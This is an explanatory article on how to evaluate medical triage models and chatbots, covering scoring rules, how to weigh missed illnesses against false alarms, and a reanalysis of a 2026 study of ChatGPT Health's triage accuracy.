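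Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that it has been widely adopted, but the default weights Hand proposed in 2009 peak at a cost ratio of 1:1 and put only 2.3% of the total weight on ratios above 10:1. Hand advises researchers who have a view about the costs to use their own weights, and anyone evaluating health advice should probably do so.

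The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and what happened, with illness counted as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. Flores and colleagues show that it equals twice the average regret when all thresholds from 0% to 100% count equally. Half the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed illness, and only 9% falls on thresholds where a missed illness is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

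*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose true risk of illness is 10%. One model estimates the risk at 0% and another at 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the model that rules out illness scores better. But if missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a risk of 9.1%. The patient's true risk is above that, so only the 25% estimate leads to the right decision.

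*Log loss* is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened. It is also an average of regret, but it weights every doubling of the cost ratio equally, so ratios from 500:1 to 1,000:1 count as much as those from 1:1 to 2:1. Suppose a model lowers its estimated probability of illness from 1% to 0.1% for someone who is ill. That person's contribution to the Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, but their contribution to log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At a cost ratio of 500:1, the threshold for sending someone to a doctor is 0.2%, so the lower estimate would mean this person is no longer sent.

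### Averaging over a plausible range

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score can favour the wrong test. In their main example, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread lets the cancer return, whereas removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. One test has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table also includes a restricted score that Flores and colleagues proposed in reply. Lower is better for both this score and the Brier score.

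| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 19:1 | Restricted Brier score (4:1 to 19:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Use the specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

The specific test and treating no one both have better Brier scores than the sensitive test. For a test that only answers yes or no, the Brier score is the error rate, so this part of the example is in effect a criticism of accuracy. But the specific test still has the better score, 0.117 against 0.139, when Assel and colleagues treat each result as a probability (the share of patients with that result whose cancer has spread).

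Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. They therefore average regret over only a plausible range of thresholds, here 5% to 20%. They first raise every estimate below 5% to 5% and lower every estimate above 20% to 20%, because differences outside the range cannot change anyone's decision. They then take the Brier score of these adjusted estimates, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by the width of the range.

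The restricted score ranks the sensitive test first, as net benefit does. Unlike net benefit at 19:1, it ranks the specific test above treating everyone, because treating everyone does poorly near the 4:1 end of the range.

Flores and colleagues also reran the rest of Assel and colleagues' comparison, which covers models that estimate risk, and report that the restricted score mostly agrees with net benefit at 19:1. This part of the rerun is less convincing, because the model they label "well calibrated" has a worse ordinary Brier score than one with the same AUC that they label as underestimating risk. That should be impossible apart from sampling error, which is tiny with a million simulated patients, so some of the labels or settings are probably wrong. The figures for the yes-or-no tests and the two simple policies are correct and easy to check by hand.

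Their example shows that restricting the range of thresholds can change which model looks best. Doctors can offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but published risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66% to 3%, equivalent to cost ratios of about 59:1 to 32:1. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score within the disputed range, with about 18% less regret.

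A similar average can handle uncertainty about the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives an adjusted version of log loss that averages cost-weighted performance over a clinically relevant range of base rates. This would suit chatbots, but like the base-rate corrections in the previous section, it assumes that real cases resemble test cases.

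Someone still has to justify the range, and an average can hide that a system is excellent at one end and harmful at the other. A decision curve over the same range would show this, so publishing both makes sense.

### What researchers report and what they should report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record which scores appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with two-way classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a smaller conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Few papers reported the Brier score or log loss.

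A stronger model's second reading confirmed the broad pattern, but the researchers checked only a handful of papers themselves. They also told the first model to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but left both off the list of labels it could use in its final summary. The survey is therefore better evidence that accuracy and AUC are common than that the Brier score and net benefit are rare. The habit is long-standing, since in an older review that Hand and colleagues cite, about 97% of the published results were error rates.

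The most thorough recent guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* by Van Calster and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It applies two tests to 32 performance measures. A measure should be *proper*, meaning that no model can expect a better score than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also either be purely statistical or correctly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only F1 fails both. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%.

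The preprint shows how an improper score can get worse when a model improves. A model called ADNEX estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is above 10%, a threshold which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the model's estimates were too low, and Van Calster and colleagues corrected them. At the 10% threshold, missed cancers fell from 20 to about 7, while false alarms rose from 164 to about 269. Accuracy dropped from 79% to 69%, and F1, kappa and balanced accuracy also got worse. Net benefit rose very slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444, because the 13 extra cancers found, each counted nine times, just outweigh the 105 extra false alarms.

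Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa and F1 for models that support medical decisions. They recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the risk estimates for people with and without the condition. Andrew Vickers, who helped devise net benefit, is a co-author. They defend AUC as a measure of discrimination but say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUC does not account for the consequences of errors.

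This guidance is for models that estimate probabilities. Researchers can't draw a calibration plot or a full ROC curve for a chatbot that gives only advice. They can still report its sensitivity and specificity together, which the guidance permits as a description, and plot its net benefit over a range of cost ratios.

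## How much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm

Test results can't show how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Some researchers have estimated this ratio by measuring the harm each error does, and others by asking patients and doctors how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Guideline committees have also set risk thresholds, each of which implies a ratio. The ratios range from less than 5:1 to more than 4,000:1.

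### What a miss does

Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp (2001), in *False-Negative Results in Screening Programs*, looked for research on people whose screening test had wrongly come back clear. They found 13 studies with figures on the medical consequences, eight on the psychological consequences and two on the costs, and judged most of this evidence weak.

Some missed diagnoses are disastrous. Babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, become severely disabled unless treatment starts early. The findings conflict for breast cancer. In a Canadian trial, screening errors delayed diagnosis by 1 to 11 months for 35% of the cancers found between screening rounds. One study found that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes more often in women whose biopsies were delayed by a clear mammogram, but a British study found no difference in prognosis. Petticrew and colleagues also found little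 evidence for the common belief that a clear result falsely reassures people, though few researchers had looked for it.

This doesn't mean the harm is small. Follow-up tests reveal a false alarm, but a missed illness may stay hidden for years, or until the person dies of something else. Researchers therefore know far more about false alarms.

Screening is also an imperfect guide to the harm a chatbot's misses would do. A woman whose mammogram misses a tumour is usually no worse off than if she had skipped the test, unless the result leads her to ignore a lump later. But false reassurance from a chatbot may lead someone to cancel a visit to the doctor.

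A closer comparison is a delay in people who already have symptoms. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, cite estimates by Sud and colleagues, who modelled delays to urgent cancer referrals in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic. A two-month delay would cut survival by 1.4% to 5.0% in breast cancer, 6.6% to 10.7% in bowel cancer and 9.1% to 11.6% in bladder cancer, depending on age. (Moore and colleagues point out that nobody has measured directly how much survival improves when doctors diagnose symptomatic cancer sooner.)

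On these estimates, two-month delays for 100 women with breast cancer would cause between one and five extra deaths. Calculating how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm also requires a judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one death.

### What a false alarm does

False alarms are common in breast screening. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?* reports that England's programme screened 2.2 million women in 2016–17 and gave more than 70,000 of them, about 3%, a false alarm. A woman's chance of having at least one grows with each round. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, about 20% of European women screened every two years from age 50 to 69 have at least one false alarm, and 3% have a needless biopsy. For women screened every year for ten years, *The WISDOM Study* puts the chance of a false alarm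 at more than half and of a needless biopsy at 7% to 9%.

A chatbot's false alarms would add up in the same way. If it wrongly sends well people to hospital 1% of the time, someone who asks about 20 harmless symptoms over the years has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If it does so 5% of the time, the chance is 64%. (Both figures assume that the errors are independent.)

A false alarm can take months to clear up. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that 64% of women with a false alarm had the all-clear after six months, and about 90% after a year. In UK data, 2.3% of women with a false alarm had a lumpectomy, an operation that removes part of the breast.

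Most women seem to get over a false alarm, though not always quickly. Gram, Lund and Slenker interviewed 126 women in Norway who had had one (*Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, 1990). Eighteen months after the screening, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with a clear result. Seven of the 126 called the false alarm the worst thing that had ever happened to them, but 98% would go for screening again. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen followed 272 Danish women for three years after the all-clear and found the ill effects shrank over time (*Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, 2015).

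Whether a study finds lasting distress may depend partly on its questionnaire. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports long-term effects in European studies but only a brief rise in anxiety in an American one. The European studies used questions written to measure the consequences of breast screening. The American study used six questions about general anxiety, which could easily miss a worry that returns only before the next mammogram.

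False alarms can also lead to later misses. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes American data in which 77% of women came back for screening after a clear result, but only 61% did after a false alarm that required an early repeat scan, and 56% after two false alarms in a row. In another dataset, the return rate fell by only 3%, but the women who stayed away had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds. A chatbot user might similarly ignore the next warning after a wasted trip to hospital. A ratio of the harm from misses to the harm from false alarms leaves this effect out if it treats each answer separately, so a false alarm is probably somewhat more harmful than studies of a single episode suggest.

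### How many false alarms patients would accept

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) asked women how many false positives they would accept for each life saved. They posted a questionnaire to 800 American women in 1997 and analysed the answers of 479 who had never had breast cancer. Of these women, 63% would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers put the actual number between 30 and 200. Women who had been through a false alarm and a biopsy were just as tolerant, with 39% accepting 10,000 or more.

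Mammography could not produce 10,000 false alarms per life saved. The researchers assumed that screening 1,000 women every year for 12 years saves two to six lives, so even if all 12,000 mammograms gave false alarms, there would be only 2,000 to 6,000 per life saved. The women who answered 10,000 or more were in effect saying that no number would put them off. Of all the women, 62% did not want to consider false positives when deciding about screening.

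None of these numbers yet measures how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, because finding a cancer doesn't always save a life. Many women whose cancer is found by a mammogram would have survived anyway, and some die despite treatment. Later writers sometimes misquote the survey as 500 false positives per missed cancer. The estimates for delayed diagnosis allow a rough conversion. If a two-month delay causes an average of 0.014 to 0.05 deaths per cancer, then 500 false alarms per life saved becomes 7 to 25 per delayed cancer, and 10,000 becomes 140 to 500. This combines an American survey about screening with a British model of people with symptoms, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

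Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, came closer to asking people how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. They had 75 patients and 50 health professionals choose between two versions of a CT scan that screens for bowel cancer. One version found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, or one extra cancer per 5,000 people screened. It also raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The researchers varied the number of extra false alarms, up to 4,250 per 5,000 people, to find the most that each participant would accept.

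The median professional accepted 1,250 false alarms to detect one extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. The researchers told everyone that one colonoscopy in 500 tears the bowel, so 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine tears. A scan with that many false alarms would also send about 90% of people for a colonoscopy, so there would be little point in having the scan first.

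These figures count false alarms per extra illness found, so they show directly how many times worse participants considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The ratios are probably not stable. When participants accepted even the highest number of false alarms, the researchers showed them extra slides about the harms, and about a third changed their minds.

The same people also answered questions about polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and their answers suggest that they paid more attention to percentages than to ratios. Patients accepted 22 false alarms for each extra person found to have polyps, and professionals accepted six. The patients' ratio for cancer was almost 200 times as high, but the loss of specificity they accepted was only about one and a half times as large, at 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. The rest of the difference comes from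 the study's design, in which the better scan found 125 extra people with polyps per 5,000 but only one extra person with cancer. People who think mainly in percentages will appear to accept a very high ratio whenever the disease is rare.

(The polyp ratios are also slightly too high. Boone and colleagues applied the loss of specificity to all 5,000 people, but a quarter of them have polyps and can't have a false alarm. Leaving those people out gives about 17:1 for patients and 4.5:1 for professionals.)

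### What doctors accept for chest pain

Emergency doctors regularly send people with chest pain home, knowing that a few of them will turn out to have a heart problem. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed clinicians on how large that risk may be. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event*, asked attendees of an online emergency medicine conference, and 126 of more than 2,000 responded. They chose, from options between 0.01% and 5%, the risk of a missed cardiac event within 30 days that they would accept before ending their investigation. Samuels and colleagues report that the answers resembled those in the earlier survey.

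Half chose 0.01% or 0.1%. Only 31% chose 1% or 2%, the range that the American College of Emergency Physicians recommended in 2018. As a decision threshold, 0.1% implies that a missed illness is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.01% implies that it is 9,999 times as bad. The recommended range implies that it is 49 to 99 times as bad.

The conversion is only fair if respondents had the downsides of further tests in mind, which the question didn't mention. Samuels and colleagues say needless admissions can lead to hospital infections, falls, further false positives, unnecessary procedures and expense. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain the very low answers. Many respondents also wanted more certainty than the usual tools provide. Patients with a low HEART score, which combines symptoms, a heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test, still have a risk of 0.8% to 1.7%.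 A second blood test lowers it to about 0.4%.

Kline and colleagues instead based the acceptable miss rate on the harms of testing. They proposed 2%, because below that level further testing is at least as likely to harm the patient as to help (reported by Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018, in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*). That implies a missed illness is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a twentieth of the ratio implied by accepting a 0.1% miss rate.

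Harskamp and colleagues asked 313 Dutch general practitioners (family doctors) about both missed illnesses and needless referrals. For patients without typical symptoms, about 71% set their highest acceptable miss rate between 0.1% and 1%. The doctors most often said they would accept 10 to 25 needless referrals for each real case, and three quarters set a limit of 50 or lower.

Both answers fit any ratio from 25:1 to 199:1, because each is an average over a group of patients and so limits the ratio rather than fixing it. A GP who thinks 25 needless referrals are worth making to catch one case considers a missed case at least 25 times as bad as a needless referral. A GP who accepts a 0.5% miss rate is content to leave 200 people at home when one of them is ill, and so considers the missed case at most 199 times as bad, since referring all 200 would mean 199 needless referrals.

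It is difficult to keep both missed illnesses and needless referrals low. Harskamp and colleagues argue that GPs relying on judgement alone could get the miss rate below 1% only by referring virtually everyone, and that limiting needless referrals to 25 to 50 means missing 1% to 5%.

GPs' actual decisions give another range. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, GPs urgently referred 157 of about 665 patients with chest pain. Of those referred, 26 had a cardiac event within six weeks, as did six of those not referred. That is about five false alarms per event caught, and about 84 correct decisions not to refer per event missed. As a group, the decisions therefore make sense if a missed event is between about 5 and 84 times as bad as a false alarm. Some of the referrals counted here as false alarms were not needless, since the study also recorded ten cases of heart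 failure, seven clots in the lungs and a torn aorta, none of which counted as a cardiac event.

### A threshold for a whole country

*Suspected cancer* (2015), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), is the guideline that GPs in England use to decide who needs urgent investigation. It generally recommends an urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry a cancer risk of at least 3%, which implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Few recommendations in the previous guideline applied to risks below 5%, a threshold that implies missing a cancer is 19 times as bad.

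The committee lowered the threshold so that doctors would find more cancers, and NICE says it took the financial and clinical costs of wider referral into account. The 32:1 ratio therefore includes the price of scans and the burden on clinics as well as the patient's lost time. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as pragmatic and based on consensus, so the ratio is not the result of a calculation. An article in Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for 3%.

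That criticism seems fair, but the exceptions to the threshold do reflect the harm of a missed illness relative to that of a false alarm. NICE sets a lower threshold for children, who have more years of life to lose, although it gives no figure. It also exempts tests that GPs can carry out or order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, because a false alarm there does much less harm than one that leads to a hospital referral.

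Moore and colleagues calculated how many more cases would qualify for urgent investigation if the threshold were lowered. They searched the 2016 records of 150,921 adults aged 40 or over for signs of 11 cancers. At a threshold of 3%, 8,576 cases qualified. At 2%, 9,291 did, an increase of 8%, but at 1% the number was 19,517, more than twice as many as at 3%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach alone, the number would rise from 211 to 5,044.

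Lowering the referral threshold from 3% to 2% would lead to 32 to 49 needless investigations for each extra cancer found, and lowering it from 2% to 1% would lead to 49 to 99. A committee that thought a missed cancer was 60 times as bad as a needless referral would want a threshold of about 1.6%. But if the extra patients filled the endoscopy clinics and made others wait, each false alarm would do more harm, and the ratio would fall. The right ratio for a health system therefore depends partly on how many people it refers for tests at its chosen threshold.

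### Why the ratios differ so much

| Source of the ratio | Nature of the false alarm | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues, patients, bowel cancer | Needless colonoscopy | 4,250 or more |
| Boone and colleagues, professionals, bowel cancer | Needless colonoscopy | 1,250 |
| Samuels and colleagues, half of respondents | More tests or admission for chest pain | 999 or more |
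| US policy on chest pain | More tests or admission for chest pain | 49 to 99 |
| Harskamp and colleagues, limits of 25 referrals and 0.5% missed | Needless urgent referral | 25 to 199 |
| NICE | Needless urgent cancer investigation | 32 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, 500 per life saved, converted | False-positive mammogram | 7 to 25 |
| Boone and colleagues, patients, polyps | Needless colonoscopy | 17 |
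| Boone and colleagues, professionals, polyps | Needless colonoscopy | 4.5 |

Some of this spread is justified, because a missed cancer is worse than a missed polyp, and a follow-up colonoscopy is worse than a follow-up blood test. A ratio for one condition and one kind of follow-up can't simply carry over to another, so a chatbot that gives advice on every symptom would need many ratios.

Much of the rest comes from how researchers put the question. All the ratios near or above 1,000:1 come from hypothetical choices, and the chest pain survey mentioned no downside to false alarms. Institutions that have to pay for follow-up, or find the staff for it, arrive at ratios between about 30:1 and 100:1. Those ratios are a better guide to what a health system can sustain, but weaker evidence of how bad a missed illness is for the patient, since an organisation with a tight budget has a reason to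 set the ratio low.

The answer also depends on who is asked. For bowel cancer, the median patient accepted more than three times as many false alarms as the median professional. In *Patient Stakeholder Versus Physician Preferences Regarding Amyloid PET Testing*, Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019) surveyed 107 patients, carers and advocates and 114 clinicians about brain scans that detect a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. Here too, the patient group worried more about a missed diagnosis, while the clinicians worried more about a wrong one. Respondents rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 9. Rating one error 9 and the other 6 doesn't mean the first is one and a half times as bad, so the survey shows the direction of the disagreement but not a ratio.

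Doctors sometimes accept fewer false alarms than the evidence supports. In the tuberculosis studies described earlier, the calculated thresholds imply that a missed case is about 32 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm, while the thresholds most physicians stated imply that it is at most 4 times as bad. Doctors may accept more false alarms for chest pain because another night of observation feels less like doing harm than a needless course of drugs.

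These differences can change which policy is best. The earlier example system was useful only at ratios between about 8:1 and 417:1. It would be worth using at NICE's ratio, but at 999:1 sending everyone to hospital would be better.

### Who should choose

The person asking has an obvious claim to decide how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, because they suffer from either mistake. People also differ too much for a single ratio to suit them all. In the mammography survey, about as many women set a limit below 500 false alarms per life saved as would accept 10,000 or more. Unlike a printed guideline, a chatbot could ask users how much they would mind a wasted trip. But the bowel screening study suggests that showing people a few slides can change such answers, and someone with chest pain can't be expected to weigh trade-offs.

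Doctors have seen what happens after a missed illness and after a needless admission, and they can adapt a general rule to each patient. Moore and colleagues found that about 20% more people qualified for urgent cancer investigation than GPs in England referred. NICE permits this discretion and tells professionals to consider each patient's needs, preferences and values. But doctors also have their own reasons to avoid one error more than the other. Petticrew and colleagues note that late diagnosis of breast cancer is among the most common grounds for malpractice claims in the United States, and that prominent cases can create pressure for more sensitive screening, whatever the downsides.

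The argument for leaving the choice to a health system is that a false alarm also harms people other than the patient. Suppose a miss does 400 units of harm, and a needless emergency visit does one unit to the patient and three to other people through longer waits and higher costs. The ratio is 400:1 if we count only harm to the patient, but 100:1 if we count harm to everyone. For a patient who minds hospitals half as much as average, the personal ratio would be 800:1, but the overall ratio would rise only to about 114:1. If all four units fell on the patient instead, for example through a large bill, halving them would double the ratio from 100:1 to 200:1. Personal preferences should therefore count for most when most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person asking, and a shared rule is easier to defend for ambulances and crowded emergency departments.

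Patients can help set a shared rule. *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles* (Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues, 2019) describes how a patient, two carers and an advocate joined the doctors choosing the questions for a guideline on the same brain scans. Several professionals objected in public comments to covering people without symptoms, but the final questions kept the groups and outcomes the patient representatives had asked for. Harskamp and colleagues want a debate that extends beyond medicine, because "science will not provide the answers" on how many referrals are acceptable to avoid missing one heart problem.

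An AI developer has the weakest claim to decide how to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms, but at present it does decide, because any model it releases strikes some balance between the two. Its incentives also have little to do with the harms. Someone whose illness the chatbot missed may sue the developer, while hospitals and patients pay for needless visits, so the developer has a reason to raise too many alarms. It also has a reason to raise too few, because users may abandon a chatbot that keeps sending them to hospital. A developer could avoid deciding alone by adopting public thresholds, such as NICE's, where they exist. But those thresholds are set for one country, and the same chatbot also answers people who live hours from a clinic or have to pay for the visit themselves.

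## The ChatGPT Health emergency test and the dispute over it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it two days later, and *Nature Medicine* published their results in February. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses, and critics argue that it depends heavily on how the researchers made the system answer.

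### Sixty cases, sixteen times each

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs or lab results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, once for each combination of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the message included someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. This produced 960 answers between 9 and 11 January, each in a new conversation.

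Three of the researchers, all physicians, set the correct answers on the four-level scale described in the first section. They chose a single level for half the vignettes (the "clear" cases) and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half (the "edge" cases). One edge scenario, swelling in one calf after a long flight, closely resembles the sore calf, and either C or D counted as correct. The three physicians agreed with one another far more closely than the emergency physicians who labelled AcuityBench did, perhaps because all three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled.

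The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the exact prompt. The prompt's instructions were to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence percentage. ChatGPT Health was to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

### Where the errors fell

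On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health chose the correct level 66.2% of the time.

| Correct level | Answers | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | – | 45 | 83 |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 8 | 119 | 1 |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 2 | 123 | 35 |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 33 | 31 | – |
| Total | 480 | 43 | 318 | 119 |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the stay-home cases, mostly by one level, and never sent any of them to the emergency department. The rate was 95% when the message contained only symptoms and 34% when it included test results. Some of this over-triage looks like reasonable advice. In one scenario, a young man has had a sore throat and a slight fever for three days. When the message included a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health always advised staying home. Without the test, it advised seeing a doctor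 within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. Staying home was the correct level in both versions, but someone who hasn't been tested has more reason to see a doctor.

The 64 emergency answers came from just two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is slightly raised. The raised carbon dioxide is a warning sign because fast breathing during an asthma attack normally lowers it. In the other scenario, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

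ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma answers and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers, always to level C. In the asthma case, it sometimes mentioned the raised carbon dioxide but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It sent the ketoacidosis patients to hospital in 27 of 32 answers, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it failed to do so.

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 answers, although OpenAI may have changed the underlying model since the first round. Across both rounds, there were 33 misses in 192 answers (17.2%), or 5 in 160 (3.1%)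 if asthma is excluded.

Neither pooled figure is a good estimate of how often the system misses emergencies. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the 960 answers aren't 960 separate tests. The emergency sample is closer to six illnesses than to 192 patients, and the result depends mostly on which six the researchers chose.

### A relative's opinion, and other influences

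According to the paper's abstract, recommendations in edge cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of edge-case answers when the message included someone's opinion, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. After adjusting for differences between vignettes, the odds of a change were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

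This is weaker evidence of dangerous reassurance than it sounds. According to the paper's methods, some of the added opinions were alarming instead of reassuring. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed an opinion stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often when the message included an opinion (15 of 112 answers, compared with 20 of 112), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

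The system's stated confidence was almost no help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

ChatGPT can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, but it did so inconsistently, a failure the triage scores don't reflect. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal lab results. The triage letter was C every time. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

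### What the errors cost

Ramaswamy and colleagues call under-triage the more consequential error but don't specify how much more it should count than over-triage. Their counts can be used to compare ChatGPT Health with sending everyone to emergency care and with sending no one. The net benefit results below are new calculations from those counts, not published findings.

The calculation needs a false-alarm rate for emergency referrals, which Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) put at about 10% in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They reuse the vignettes to work out the cost ratio implied by a model's advice. Their main analysis covers 64 emergency answers and 512 others, and excludes the edge cases in which C and D were both correct. The counts in the supplement confirm the rate. ChatGPT Health sent 35 clear C cases, 15 edge cases between B and C, and at most one other case to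 the emergency department, for a total of 50 or 51 out of 512.

Twenty-two of these false alarms came from a single scenario, sudden weakness on one side of the face. The cause was Bell's palsy, which usually gets better, but a person at home can't easily tell it from a stroke.

The tool caught 31 emergencies and raised 51 false alarms, so using it is better than sending no one to the emergency department if a miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. It missed 33 emergencies and spared 461 people a trip, so sending everyone is better if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad. NICE's cancer threshold implies that a miss is 32 times as bad, and by that standard, sending every patient in these vignettes straight to the emergency department would have been better than using the tool.

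One in nine of these test cases was an emergency, but the share among real users is surely much lower. The table shows how the results change if that share is 2%, and if the tool's sensitivity is measured on different sets of emergencies.

| Emergencies used to measure sensitivity | Share caught | Share of users with an emergency | Beats "send no one" above | Beats "send everyone" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
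| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 48% | 11% | 1.6:1 | 14:1 |
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 48% | 2% | 10:1 | 86:1 |
| All six illnesses | 83% | 2% | 6:1 | 257:1 |
| All except asthma | 97% | 2% | 5:1 | 1,400:1 |

At a 2% base rate, the tool would be useful at NICE's ratio even if it caught only 48% of emergencies. The lower limit is fairly stable, between 5:1 and 10:1, because it depends mainly on the false alarms. The upper limit rises more than fivefold when asthma, one of the six illnesses, is left out, so we can't tell from this test whether a very cautious person should rely on the tool.

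Grouping the levels into two also hides how mild most of the errors were. Under the invented four-level harm scores from the second section, the 83 stay-home cases that the tool rated too urgent make up half of the 162 errors on clear cases but at most 6% of the harm. The 33 missed emergencies make up a fifth of the errors and at least 84% of the harm. The tool's errors total between 370 and 391 units of harm, depending on exactly which levels it assigned, compared with 310 for sending all 480 cases to the emergency department.

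### Whether the answer format caused the misses

A reviewer also told Ramaswamy and colleagues that real patients don't write like the prompt, and suggested letting the system answer freely and then sorting its answers into levels. The researchers kept the forced choice because it made the answers easy to compare, but listed it as a limitation.

In March, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that the evaluation format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since added a second study and softened the claim in the current version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

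The first study tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. The researchers collected 1,275 answers to prompts with exam-style rules like those in the original test, and 850 answers to ordinary patient messages with no rules. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into levels. Accuracy on matched cases was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them.

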